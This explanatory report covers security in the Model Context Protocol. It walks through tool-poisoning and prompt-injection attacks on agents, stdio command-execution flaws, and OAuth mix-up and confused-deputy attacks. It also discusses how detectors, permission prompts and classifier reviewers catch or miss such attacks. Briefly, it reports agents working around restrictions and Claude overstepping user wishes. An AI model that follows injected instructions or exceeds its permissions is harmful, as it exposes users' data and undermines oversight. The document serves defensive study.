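| 0.5 | 97.1% | 13.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.7 | 94.1% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 91.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

The zero in the last row comes from 479 calls, too few to rule out a rate of several false alarms per thousand. Even that rate would be much lower than the false-alarm rate of either the text scanner or the code comparison. An alarm in the third column may also be useful, since a poisoned tool is connected. In all seven model settings, MindGuard named the right tool for at least 95% of the attacks it detected. It added less than a second per call and used no extra tokens.

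MindGuard needs the model's attention scores, which people who use a model through a company's API do not have. The model's provider would have to run it, or an organisation could run it on an open-weight model it hosts. MindGuard also ignores calls to the poisoned tool itself, so it does not protect against a malicious tool that the model chooses over similar ones.

An attacker might also find wording that changes the call without attracting much attention. Wang and colleagues argue that this would be difficult, because a description must influence the model for the attack to work, but they acknowledge they have no proof. They did not test attacks optimised against MindGuard. Other detectors have done badly against such attacks. GRAFT, for example, found descriptions that got past five detectors.

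### Who could run the checks

| Check | What it requires | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|
| Text scan | The tool's definition | A registry, framework, host or company reviewer |
| Pinning | A record of the approved definition | The host, or a framework that keeps the record for it |
| Signature | The publisher's public key | A registry, client or host |
| Code comparison | The tool's source code | A registry or reviewer with access to the code |
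| Attention | The model's internal state | The model's provider, or whoever runs an open-weight model |

A host could run the first three checks because it receives every definition and knows what the user has approved. A check in a shared library, such as a framework or a software development kit (SDK), could protect many applications, so Shaikh and Montaruli reported their findings to the organisations responsible for such libraries.

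### Five rejected reports

They sent five reports to four organisations, and all five were rejected. The replies, as Shaikh and Montaruli quote them, gave different reasons.

| Software | Subject of the report | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| MCP SDK | Rug pulls | The protection is "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls" |
| LangChain | Authenticity of data from servers | The library should pass on information exactly as it receives it, and is "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation" |
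| LangChain | A function that skips checking arguments against the schema for MCP tools | The function works as intended |
| AutoGen (Microsoft) | Changes to a tool's schema | The attacker must already control the server, and AutoGen's documentation describes MCP servers as trusted |
| Haystack (deepset) | Tool poisoning | This is how trusted configuration behaves, and users should vet outside servers as they would any other service |

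The SDK maintainers are right about notifications, since a malicious server can change a tool without announcing it. But a host that pins definitions doesn't need the announcement, because it compares the current text with the pinned version. Reviewing tool calls is also weaker protection than the maintainers' reply suggests. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the user reviewed and approved the harmful call because the stolen messages were out of view.

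LangChain has a good argument against scanning inside the library. Removing suspicious sentences would sometimes damage honest descriptions, and the application's developer knows more about which servers to trust. The argument is less convincing against pinning, because the library could report that a definition no longer matches the approved version without editing it.

Microsoft's reply makes most sense for a local server that runs with all the user's privileges, because whoever controls that program can read the user's files without deceiving a model. The operator of a remote weather server, by contrast, has no direct access to the user's email, but can gain it through the agent by using a poisoned description. Controlling the server is therefore not the same as controlling everything the agent can reach.

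Deepset is right that developers should vet the outside services they use, and it agreed to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation. But a tool description can directly influence what the agent does next, whereas an ordinary web service returns data to code that the developer wrote. Vetting a remote server once also gives developers little assurance about the descriptions it sends later.

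The last two replies depend on someone having had good reason to trust the server. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that the MCP specification similarly treats descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This can work for a company that runs its own servers or reviews each one. But servers also spread as packages, registry entries and shared configuration files, so an attacker may only need to publish one that somebody installs. The user may choose it by name, and the coalition warns of malicious servers with names close to those of legitimate ones. Users can add such a server simply because they want the tool, so its presence in a configuration doesn't show that anyone inspected it.

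Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that nobody at any layer accepts responsibility for protecting agents against tool poisoning. The replies to their reports do assign it to the host's developer or the person who configures the server, but host developers have to build the checks themselves because the libraries they use don't include them. The reports went only to the makers of an SDK and three frameworks, so the replies don't show how the makers of finished hosts, such as Cursor or Claude Desktop, would have responded.

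### What the NSA asks adopters to add

The NSA puts much of the work on the organisations that adopt MCP. Its guidance quotes the protocol's own documentation, which acknowledges that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level. Among the gaps the agency identifies are:

- **Approval of changes.** A server that users already trust can often change what it does, or what data it uses, without asking them again.
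- **Access control.** The protocol does not require a session to have an identity, and it has no way to exchange role-based permissions when a connection starts.
- **Credentials.** The core specification does not require access tokens to expire or be replaced.
- **Records.** Implementers decide what to log, and many log little or nothing.
- **Message integrity.** MCP relies on encryption of the connection and does not check whether a message has been altered.

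The NSA asks adopters to choose actively maintained servers, audit their code and run them locally where possible. It also advises caution about letting agents discover new tools automatically unless the system verifies where the tools come from. For each call, it recommends validating the arguments against the schema, restricting what the tool can reach and logging the exact parameters and the identities involved. A developer whose library skips schema validation, as in the second LangChain report, would have to add that check.

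Some of these measures would help against altered descriptions, though the NSA does not specifically recommend pinning them. It does recommend signing messages and setting an expiry time, which protects them from tampering and reuse in transit, but a malicious server's messages would still carry valid signatures. Logs can help investigators find the source of an attack but do not stop the first harmful call.

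The NSA (2026) warned when it announced the guidance on 20 May 2026 that the weaknesses are not isolated and that patching one interface would not fix them. Large organisations may have the staff to follow the advice, but someone who installs a calendar server at home is unlikely to audit the code or monitor outgoing traffic.

### Which layers remain exposed

Adopters can buy or install products that do some of this work, but these protect some parts of the system much better than others. Rostamzadeh and colleagues checked 13 products against 49 attacks, which they sorted into six layers by where a defender could first stop each attack. They counted an attack as covered if a product's design could reasonably let it detect, block or limit the attack, so coverage is a judgement about design rather than a measured detection rate.

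| Layer | Best coverage by one product | Median of the 13 products |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 44% | 11% |
| Host application | 38% | 8% |
| Client and SDK | 36% | 9% |
| Server and tool execution | 50% | 33% |
| Network connection | 50% | 0% |
| Registry and supply chain | 100% | 17% |

Ten of the products cover none of the network attacks. The host has the second-lowest median, 8%, although Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe it as the last point at which software can check the model's decision before a tool runs. In their example of a rug pull, the server passes the registry's checks and gets the user's approval, then begins to misbehave, which only the host can detect.

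The percentages are rough, and the survey is inconsistent about the registry layer. Its summary lists a product called ToolHive as covering every attack in that layer, but its detailed list marks ToolHive as not covering tool poisoning, which is one of those attacks. The detailed list marks 11 of the 13 products as covering tool poisoning. That may be true of their design, but it does not mean they would catch most poisoned descriptions. The scanner that Shaikh and Montaruli tested would also count as covering tool poisoning, and it missed 25 of their 45 scenarios.

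## What can go wrong in the connection between an agent and a server?

A server can harm its users even if its tool descriptions are accurate and the model makes no mistakes. A local server runs on the user's machine and can do damage as soon as it starts. A client connects to a remote server over HTTP, and the main danger there is that an attacker obtains or misuses the access token the client sends.

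### Starting a local server

Hosts usually communicate with local servers through stdio (standard input and output), the channels that an operating system gives every program for reading and writing text. The host must first start the server. Its configuration file holds a command, a list of arguments and sometimes a few settings, such as an access key. Cantina, a security company, explains that MCP's official SDKs launch the command as a process on the user's machine.

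A server that the host starts as a local process normally has the same rights as the user. A calendar server started this way can usually read the user's documents and SSH keys and send them over the internet, even if none of its tools offers to do so. It can do this before the host requests the tool list, and without triggering a prompt about a tool call. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". According to the policy, the stdio transport is not a sandbox, and anyone who wants to run a server with fewer rights has to enforce those limits separately.

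The Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes three ways to attack through a local server. An attacker can put a harmful command in a configuration that the user installs, hide harmful code in the server, or reach a poorly protected server that is already running. To counter the first, a host with one-click installation must show the user the exact command in full, warn that it will run code, and wait for approval. The November 2025 release introduced this requirement, according to Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026). It helps users catch an obviously strange command, but many legitimate servers start with `npx` and a package name, and users can't tell from that what code `npx` will download.

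### The MCP Inspector flaw

The third kind of attack affected the MCP Inspector, an Anthropic tool that developers use to test servers. It consists of a web page, where the developer enters settings, and a proxy, a program that starts the server and relays messages to it. Before version 0.14.1, the proxy did not check who was sending it requests, and a request could contain a command for the proxy to run.

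The proxy normally ran on the developer's own machine, but a malicious web page could reach it through the browser on that machine. *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (Lumelsky, 2025) describes such an attack, which involves no model or malicious server. A developer starts the Inspector by following the official quickstart guide and then visits the malicious page. A script on the page sends a request to 0.0.0.0, a network address that leads back to the same machine and that some browsers failed to block. The proxy receives the request and runs the attacker's command.

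NVD's *CVE-2025-49596 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists GitHub's severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Anthropic received a first report in March 2025 and another in April from Lumelsky's company, Oligo Security. The fixed version requires a secret token with each request and checks which website the request comes from.

A second flaw, found later in the Inspector, led to the same result. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Modelcontextprotocol/Inspector package* describes how an untrusted remote server could return a specially written redirect address that ran a script inside the Inspector's page. The script could then use the proxy to run commands on the developer's machine. Checking where requests come from does little to stop this, because the script runs inside the legitimate page. Version 0.16.6 fixed the flaw by handling redirect addresses more strictly.

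### OX Security's report on stdio

In April 2026, the security company OX Security argued in *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* that the problem lay in the protocol's design. The report points out that the official SDKs run whatever command an application gives them, so an attacker who can influence the configuration can take over the machine. The researchers ran commands on six production platforms and listed ten affected products.

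OX's researchers found four ways an attacker could reach the server configuration. Some web applications let visitors enter the settings for a server, in several cases without logging in. Others accepted only approved commands, but the researchers got around the restriction. In code editors, an injected instruction could make the agent edit the configuration file itself, and Windsurf was the only editor where this required no action from the user. Finally, an attacker could publish a malicious server in a registry. Of the 11 registries OX tried, 9 accepted its harmless test entry.

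The estimate of 200,000 vulnerable servers is much less certain than these demonstrations. OX found about 7,000 publicly accessible servers, and VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that the larger number is an extrapolation from them. It is an upper estimate, and OX did not test the 200,000 servers individually.

Anthropic declined to change the protocol. OX says Anthropic considers stdio's behaviour a secure default and leaves it to developers to check their inputs, but VentureBeat notes that the only word Anthropic put on record was "expected". Flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* collects similar answers from other developers. FastMCP's developers, who make a framework for building servers, said that stdio starts a process by design. Cursor's developers said that the user has to accept any change to the configuration file. After OX's first report,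 Anthropic did add a warning to its security policy that developers should use stdio adapters with caution.

According to TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the maintainers defend leaving stdio alone on the grounds that a universal standard should not restrict what developers build with it. ARMO, another security company, argued that starting a local server is no more dangerous than installing a package from npm. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* accepts the technical point but argues that a protocol's designers bear some responsibility when so many applications repeat the same mistake.

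ARMO's comparison fits a user who chooses and installs a server, but not a web application that runs a command typed by a visitor, because the machine's owner never chose that program. The application's developer is best placed to prevent this, but a safer default in the SDK would protect users of applications whose developers overlooked the danger. OX proposed that the SDKs accept only commands on an approved list, or only servers declared in a manifest. A list of commands may not be enough. OX's own table includes the framework Upsonic, which had such a list, but attackers could bypass it through the arguments to `npx` and `npm`, which can run any package.

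### How a client gets a token for a remote server

A remote server runs none of its code on the user's machine, but it needs to know whose data a request may touch. MCP uses OAuth for this, a widely used standard that lets an application act on an account without learning the user's password. The user logs in to an authorization server, which issues access tokens. It may belong to the MCP server's operator or to another company. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the steps:

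1. The client sends the MCP server a request without a token. The server refuses it and returns the address of a document about itself.
2. The client reads the document to learn which authorization server to use, then fetches that server's details.
3. The client identifies itself to the authorization server with a client ID.
4. The client creates a random secret and opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser. It includes a hash of the secret, the scopes it wants and the address of the MCP server the token is for.
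5. The user logs in and approves the request.
6. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client's redirect address with an authorization code.
7. The client sends the code and the secret to the authorization server, which compares the secret with the hash and returns an access token.
8. The client attaches the token to every request it makes to the MCP server.

The secret and its hash form a protection called PKCE, which prevents a thief who intercepts only the code from exchanging it for a token. The token has no equivalent protection, so requests made with a stolen token look legitimate to the server. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* therefore recommends that tokens expire quickly.

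A malicious server can do harm before the user has logged in, because it supplies the addresses that the client fetches in the first two steps. If the client runs inside a company's network or on a cloud provider's machines, the server can direct it to internal addresses that outsiders cannot reach, such as the cloud provider's metadata service, which may return credentials. The Model Context Protocol's guidance advises these clients to block private network addresses and to check redirects as carefully as the original address.

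### Reusing another client's consent

Some MCP servers are proxies for another company's service, such as file storage. Suppose Maya uses a proxy to connect an AI application called Desk to her stored files. The storage service shows her a prompt to allow or refuse the proxy access to her files. She allows it, and the service leaves a cookie in her browser so that it can skip the prompt next time.

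The proxy uses the same client ID at the storage service for every application, but it lets any application register with it and receive a separate ID. An attacker registers a new client with the attacker's website as the redirect address, then sends Maya a link that starts an authorization request for this client. When she clicks it, the proxy forwards her browser to the storage service. The service recognises the cookie and the proxy's usual ID, so it skips the consent page. The proxy then sends an authorization code to the attacker's website, and the attacker exchanges the code for a token that gives access to Maya's files.

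PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the attacker started the request and knows the secret. Maya allowed the proxy to act for Desk, and it used the same permission to act for the attacker, which makes it a confused deputy.

To prevent the attack, a proxy must ask Maya for consent to each new client before it forwards her to the storage service. The consent page must name the client, list the scopes it requests and show the redirect address. The proxy must also record which clients each user has approved and accept a redirect address only if it exactly matches the registered one. According to the guidance, the proxy should not set the cookie that tracks the request until Maya has approved the request, because setting it earlier could let an attacker bypass the consent page with a specially written link.

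### Tokens at the wrong server

A company's authorization server may issue tokens for several MCP servers, such as one for calendars and one for payroll. If the payroll server checks only who issued a token, anyone who controls the calendar server can take the token an employee sends there and use it to read that employee's payroll records.

The remedy is to bind each token to an audience, the server that is meant to receive it. Desk names the calendar server in the `resource` parameter of its request, and an authorization server that supports the parameter records that address in the token. The payroll server then compares the audience with its own address:

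```
Audience in Maya's token:       https://calendar.example.com
Payroll server's own address:   https://payroll.example.com
Result:                         reject the token
```

This also helps against a malicious server that falsely lists an honest company's authorization server as its own. The client might obtain a genuine token there and send it to the malicious server, but the token's audience would be the malicious server, so it would not work on the company's servers. The specification requires clients to send the parameter even if the authorization server ignores it, and requires MCP servers to reject tokens meant for anyone else. If an authorization server does not record an audience, the MCP server must verify in another way that the token was meant for it.

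In token passthrough, a server accepts a token issued for another service and forwards it to that service unchanged. A developer might do this to avoid obtaining a separate token. Suppose an MCP server for a code-hosting service accepts Maya's code-hosting token from any client and passes it on. The MCP server may be unable to tell its clients apart, and the requests may appear in the code host's logs under the wrong program's name. Someone with a stolen token could also send requests to the code host through the MCP server.

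The specification forbids token passthrough. An MCP server that needs another service must act as an OAuth client of that service and obtain its own token for it. Desk then uses one token with the MCP server, and the MCP server uses a different one with the code host, so each service can detect a token that wasn't issued for it.

### The mix-up attack

A client that uses several authorization servers can confuse one with another. In a mix-up attack, an attacker who runs one of these servers exploits the confusion to get an authorization code issued by an honest one. MCP clients are particularly exposed because a single client often connects to many servers, as Model Context Protocol noted when it announced the release candidate of the July 2026 specification. The attacker "doesn't need to break the crypto", as Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* puts it, and only has to make the client attribute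 a response to the wrong server.

Suppose Maya already uses Desk with Northmail, an honest email service. She now wants to connect Recipebox, a recipe server run by the attacker. Northmail and Recipebox each have their own authorization server.

1. Desk creates a secret and opens Recipebox's authorization page in Maya's browser, together with the hash of the secret.
2. Recipebox immediately redirects the browser to Northmail's authorization page. It keeps Desk's hash and redirect address, but changes the request to ask for access to Maya's mail.
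3. Maya sees a genuine Northmail page that asks whether Desk may read her mail. She trusts both and approves.
4. Northmail sends the browser back to Desk with an authorization code.
5. Desk assumes that the code came from Recipebox, because that is where it started. It sends the code and the secret to Recipebox.
6. Recipebox passes both to Northmail under Desk's client ID and receives a token for Maya's mail.

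The last step works if Desk, like many desktop applications, has no password of its own that Northmail checks. PKCE doesn't prevent this because Desk itself sends the secret, and the `resource` parameter doesn't help because Recipebox can replace it before the request reaches Northmail. Even an attentive user may not find it strange that a recipe server leads to an email login, because many sites let people log in through another company.

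The defence is to have each authorization server identify itself when it returns a code, through a parameter called `iss`, for issuer. Before opening the browser, Desk records which issuer it expects. At step 5 it compares the two:

```
Issuer that Desk recorded:      https://auth.recipebox.example
Issuer returned with the code:  https://auth.northmail.example
Result:                         discard the response
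```

Desk never sends the code, so Recipebox has nothing to exchange. The comparison has to be exact. Desk must also take the expected issuer from metadata it has validated, because otherwise Recipebox could claim to be Northmail from the start.

Lauber (2026) proposed adding this check to MCP in March, and the July specification made it a requirement for clients. Authorization servers, however, only "should" include the parameter. What a client does therefore depends on whether the authorization server's metadata advertises support for it:

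| Metadata advertises `iss`? | Response contains `iss`? | What the client must do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer |
| Yes | No | Reject the response |
| No | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer |
| No | No | Continue |

The last row leaves a gap. Desk looks for `iss` support in the metadata of the server it believes it is using. In this attack that server is Recipebox, and the attacker can choose not to advertise support. If Northmail doesn't send `iss` either, Desk continues and the attack works. When it released the specification, Model Context Protocol (2026) wrote that the change "closes an authorization-server mix-up hole", but it acknowledges in the specification's security considerations that the check gives no protection where the honest server omits the parameter. The maintainers expect to require authorization servers to send it in a future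 version.

### Authorization across five releases

MCP gained these protections gradually. The launch specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), left authentication and authorization out of the core protocol, so developers who needed them had to create their own.

| Release | Main change to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | None in the core protocol |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
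| June 2025 | Clients must name the server a token is for |
| November 2025 | Clients can identify themselves with a metadata document |
| July 2026 | Clients must check the issuer when a response includes it |

The new framework, which the March change list, Model Context Protocol (2025), describes as comprehensive, needed a substantial revision three months later. The June list, Model Context Protocol (2025), states that the `resource` parameter is required to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. The June release also separated the roles of checking and issuing tokens. MCP servers became "resource servers", which check tokens, and clients gained a standard way to find the authorization server that issues them.

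The November 2025 release changed how clients identify themselves. Until then, many clients had relied on dynamic registration, in which an application registers with an authorization server and receives a new ID. An attacker can register in the same way, as in the proxy attack. Under the new method, the client's ID is the web address of a client metadata document, from which the authorization server fetches the client's name and permitted redirect addresses. An attacker can still copy a well-known client's name, but cannot publish a document at that client's address.

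Parecki, who contributed to this part of the specification, wrote in *Client Registration and Enterprise Management in the November 2025 MCP Authorization Spec* (2025) that the aim was a system that works for large companies as well as hobbyists. To that end, the same release introduced Cross App Access, which lets an organisation, rather than its individual employees, authorise connections.

Metadata documents don't fully protect desktop applications, which often receive authorization codes at a `localhost` address on the user's machine. An attacker's program on that machine can present the legitimate client's web address as its ID, listen on a local port and collect the code, while the consent page shows the user the legitimate client's name. The Model Context Protocol's security considerations require authorization servers to show where the code will go and recommend extra warnings when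 the destination is `localhost`.

The July 2026 release deprecated dynamic registration in favour of these documents, though it still works for older systems. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also requires clients to store credentials separately for each authorization server and never use one server's credentials with another. Authorization remains optional in MCP, so a remote server can accept requests from anyone and still comply with the protocol. A local server that uses stdio should take its credentials from its environment.

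### Handles in place of sessions

The July 2026 release also made MCP stateless, meaning the protocol no longer links one request to the next. Previously, a client and a remote server began with a handshake to agree on a protocol version and tell each other which capabilities they supported. The server could then issue a session ID, which the client included in a header of every later request.

| | November 2025 protocol | July 2026 protocol |
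|---|---|---|
| Version and capabilities | Exchanged once, in a handshake | Included in every request |
| Link between requests | Session ID in an HTTP header | None in the protocol |
| Unfinished work on the server | Attached to the session | Found through a handle |
| Does the model see the identifier? | No | Yes |

A handle is an identifier that a server creates for data it needs to keep between calls. For example, a shop's `create_basket` tool returns a basket ID, and the model passes that ID as an argument to `add_item`. The protocol treats the handle like any other argument.

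The maintainers removed sessions mainly because a busy service runs many copies of the same server, and sessions forced it to send each client back to the same copy or give all the copies shared storage. Now any copy can answer any request. They also argue that visible handles work better than hidden session data because the model can reason about them and pass them between tools. The redesign has some security benefits too. A server can ask the user for information only while it is processing a request, so every prompt is tied to a request. Each request also includes its method and tool in HTTP headers, so a company's gateway can check every call without reading the whole message.

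Critics such as Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, point out that the handle is a string in the conversation, so an instruction hidden in a support ticket could make the agent copy it into a message to the attacker. The handle works as a credential if the server gives access to anyone who presents it. The old session ID was also worth stealing, but it stayed in a header, outside the model's context window.

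The maintainers' security guidance describes the same attack as "state handle hijacking" and forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as proof of identity. A server that uses authorization must verify every request, and should store each handle together with the user it belongs to. Suppose an attacker named Rolf has obtained the ID of Maya's basket and sends it with his own valid token:

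```
Request from Rolf:        basket_id = 7f3a
Server without a check:   look up 7f3a            ->  Maya's basket
Server with a check:      look up (Rolf, 7f3a)    ->  not found
```

The server has to take the user's identity from the verified token. If it accepted a user name from the arguments, Rolf could enter Maya's. Checking that the handle belongs to the token's user also protects Maya when an attacker plants their own handle in her conversation so that her agent puts her data in the attacker's basket. The check cannot stop an injected instruction that makes her agent misuse her own basket, because the handle and the token are both hers.

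So Kale's headline describes what happens on a badly built server. The specification's maintainers and their critics largely agree on the remedy but differ in emphasis. Kale sees the release mainly as shifting security work from the protocol to developers, and Descope, an identity company, similarly writes that the security property the identifier carried "is now yours to keep". The maintainers made one change to the protocol itself to address the problem. They removed the request that listed a server's long-running tasks, because without sessions they saw no safe way to limit the list to one client's tasks.

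A server without authorization cannot tie a handle to a verified user. It can only make handles too long and random to guess, and set them to expire. Neither measure helps much if an injected instruction makes the agent reveal a handle that is still valid.

### Interfaces supplied by servers

MCP Apps, an official extension in the July 2026 release, lets a server supply an interactive page, such as a form or a chart, for the host to display. The page can contain code written by the server's author, so the host puts it in a sandboxed iframe, which displays one web page inside another and restricts what the inner page can do to the outer one.

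The server must declare its page templates in advance so the host can inspect them before anything runs. If a user presses a button that calls a tool, the page sends the request to the host in the same format as other MCP messages. The host then applies the same consent rules and keeps the same records as it does for a call from the model.

Kale is concerned about stored cross-site scripting, an old weakness of websites in which an attacker saves a script as ordinary content and it runs when someone else views the page. Suppose a server displays support tickets in an MCP App, and the template inserts each ticket's text into the page without neutralising it. If an attacker posts a ticket that contains a script, the script runs inside the frame when Maya opens the ticket. Someone reviewing the template might notice the careless insertion but would not see the script, because it arrives later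 as data.

The sandbox should keep the script away from the host's page and Maya's files. Inside the frame, the script can still read the other tickets on display, show Maya a false message or request a tool call from the host. Kale notes that the host may also be connected to source code, a terminal and other servers. The harm the script can do then depends on which tool calls the host allows from that page and whether Maya notices that an approval request is unrelated to the ticket she opened.

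## What do permission prompts, scopes and sandboxes stop?

An agent with a valid token for the right server can still email a payroll file to a stranger. Several controls may prevent this, and they differ mainly in what enforces them. They range from the weakest, which depend on the model following a rule, to the strongest, where the operating system blocks an action regardless of the model's output.

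| What enforces the control | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own compliance | Injected instructions that the model recognises | New wording, and the model's own bad decisions |
| The user's click | Calls that look wrong in the dialog | Hidden arguments, and harmful calls that look plausible |
| The host's policy | Calls and data transfers outside the rules | Harm within the rules, or where the host can't see it |
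| The credential's scope | Actions on resources the token doesn't cover | Misuse of the resources it does cover |
| The operating system | Access to blocked files, programs and addresses | Data sent to an allowed address |

### Relying on the model

Developers sometimes put a security rule in text that only the model reads, without enforcing it in code. For example, a tool's description might say that reports may go only to company addresses, while the tool's code accepts any address. An attacker can then get a report sent elsewhere by injecting an instruction that the model follows instead of the description. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), a framework for testing MCP servers, traces many failures to such mistakes, including servers that don't validate their arguments.

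Some models resist such instructions well without any other control. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test by Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against coding agents. With permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, compared with 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic commissioned the test. The attackers had optimised their texts against an older Claude model, so an attacker who adapted to the newer ones might do better.

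Agents also work around restrictions when nobody is attacking them, as they did in incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. These incidents are a reason to enforce limits outside the model.

### Asking the user

A host can ask the user for approval when a server is installed or before each tool call. Approval at installation can keep out a server that the user distrusts, but the user has to decide before the server has done anything. That approval then usually covers every later call and, without pinning, every later description. According to the Model Context Protocol project's blog post on annotations, most clients treat any installed server as trustworthy and make no finer distinctions.

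When an agent asks for approval before each call, the user can judge a specific action. OpenAI lets Codex users approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. The second option saves time, but the user approves future calls without seeing their arguments.

A permission dialog may not show everything the user needs to judge a request. In Invariant Labs' demonstrations, one Cursor dialog omitted a stolen key that the request contained, and another pushed a stolen chat history out of view. A better dialog could show every argument in full, but it couldn't show where the model got them.

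Suppose a user asks an agent to send an invoice, and the permission prompt shows a call to `send_email` with the address accounts@northside.example. The model could have taken this address from the user's contacts, the invoice or the description of an unrelated tool. In the attack that Li and colleagues studied, the host loads the poisoned tool into the same system prompt as the legitimate ones, and the model writes its call from all of that text. The call doesn't record which passage the address came from, so the user can approve the email without learning that an attacker chose the recipient. Asking the model to explain the call may not help, because a poisoned description can also supply a convincing reason.

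### How carefully people read the prompts

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept nearly every permission request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, put the share at 93%, and by August the company reported 97%. Most requests are for routine commands, so these rates don't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently will say no when they stop to read.

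Anthropic also tested whether users pay attention to permission prompts. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer would. The decline is consistent with fatigue, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest to click.

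Many users bypass at least some permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command. Another 43% allow a whole interpreter, such as Python, which is nearly the same because a Python program can run other commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of users in its internal traffic allowed every command beginning with "python".

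One remedy is to prompt users less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The agent can run commands inside the sandbox without asking, and it prompts the user only when it tries to reach something outside. The post does not report whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

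### A second model as the reviewer

Both companies now let a model take over most approvals. In Anthropic's auto mode, a second language model acts as a classifier and reviews each action that simpler rules haven't already allowed. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds tool outputs, where injected instructions usually arrive, and the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to make a bad decision.

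This protects the classifier, but like the user, it can't always tell what prompted an action. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's name in a query result or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because many harmful actions, such as posting a file of passwords to an unknown website, look wrong whatever prompted them.

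The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study with paid testers. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and missed only 6 that they caught. In March 2026 it did less well on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond the user's wishes, missing 17% of them. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

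In the Trajectory Labs test, no attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. Almost none had succeeded without it, so the result is little evidence of how well the classifier works. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative, because the attack success rate fell from 19.03% to 5.83% when Codex's equivalent, Auto-review, was on. In Auto-review, a separate agent considers the user's intent and the likely impact of each request to leave the sandbox. Sessions in this mode stop for human approval about 200 times less often than under manual approval.

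### Tool annotations

A host that wants to reserve its prompts for risky calls has to know which calls are risky. MCP's tool annotations offer the server's own answer. The protocol has had four such hints since March 2025:

| Annotation | What `true` means | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not change its environment | `false` |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | `true` |
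| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | `false` |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems | `true` |

A host that follows the cautious defaults treats an unlabelled tool as one that can make destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat and may bring in untrusted text. But many servers provide no annotations, and hosts differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

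The server's author sets each tool's annotations, and the protocol does not check them. A malicious server can label a tool as read-only and have it delete files. If the host skips confirmation for read-only tools, the user won't see the prompt that might have stopped the deletion. During the design discussion, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The specification calls every annotation a hint and leaves each client to decide how much weight to give it.

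In a post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers distinguish hints from contracts. A hint informs a decision and is still useful if some servers get it wrong, as with a display name or a warning icon. A protection that works only when a server's label is true needs a contract, which the maintainers assign to the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime. For example, a guarantee that a tool can't send data out has to come from network controls or a sandbox.

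According to the same post, no MCP client yet shows annotations in its approval prompts or lets users filter tools by them. The closest widely used feature is the read-only mode of GitHub's server, which about 17% of its users turn on. That mode would have stopped the agent in the GitHub demonstration from publishing private details in a pull request.

GitHub and OpenAI have jointly proposed further annotations for trust and sensitivity. A host could use them to detect when a session has read untrusted text, and then require approval for any call that might send data out. The annotations would still be only hints, but the host would enforce the rule based on them.

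### CaMeL: following the data

In a system with enforced policies, ordinary software checks each call, and no injected text can persuade it to make an exception. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later system based on it, describes the design, which works in roughly these steps:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees emails, web pages or other tool results.
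2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. If the program needs something from untrusted text, such as a date in an email, a "quarantined" model with no access to tools extracts it. The interpreter stores the answer as a variable.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each call, a policy examines the tool, the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

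An instruction hidden in an email can therefore mislead the quarantined model, but it can't add a step to the program. It may still corrupt a value the program uses, and the tags and policies in the last two steps are meant to limit that damage.

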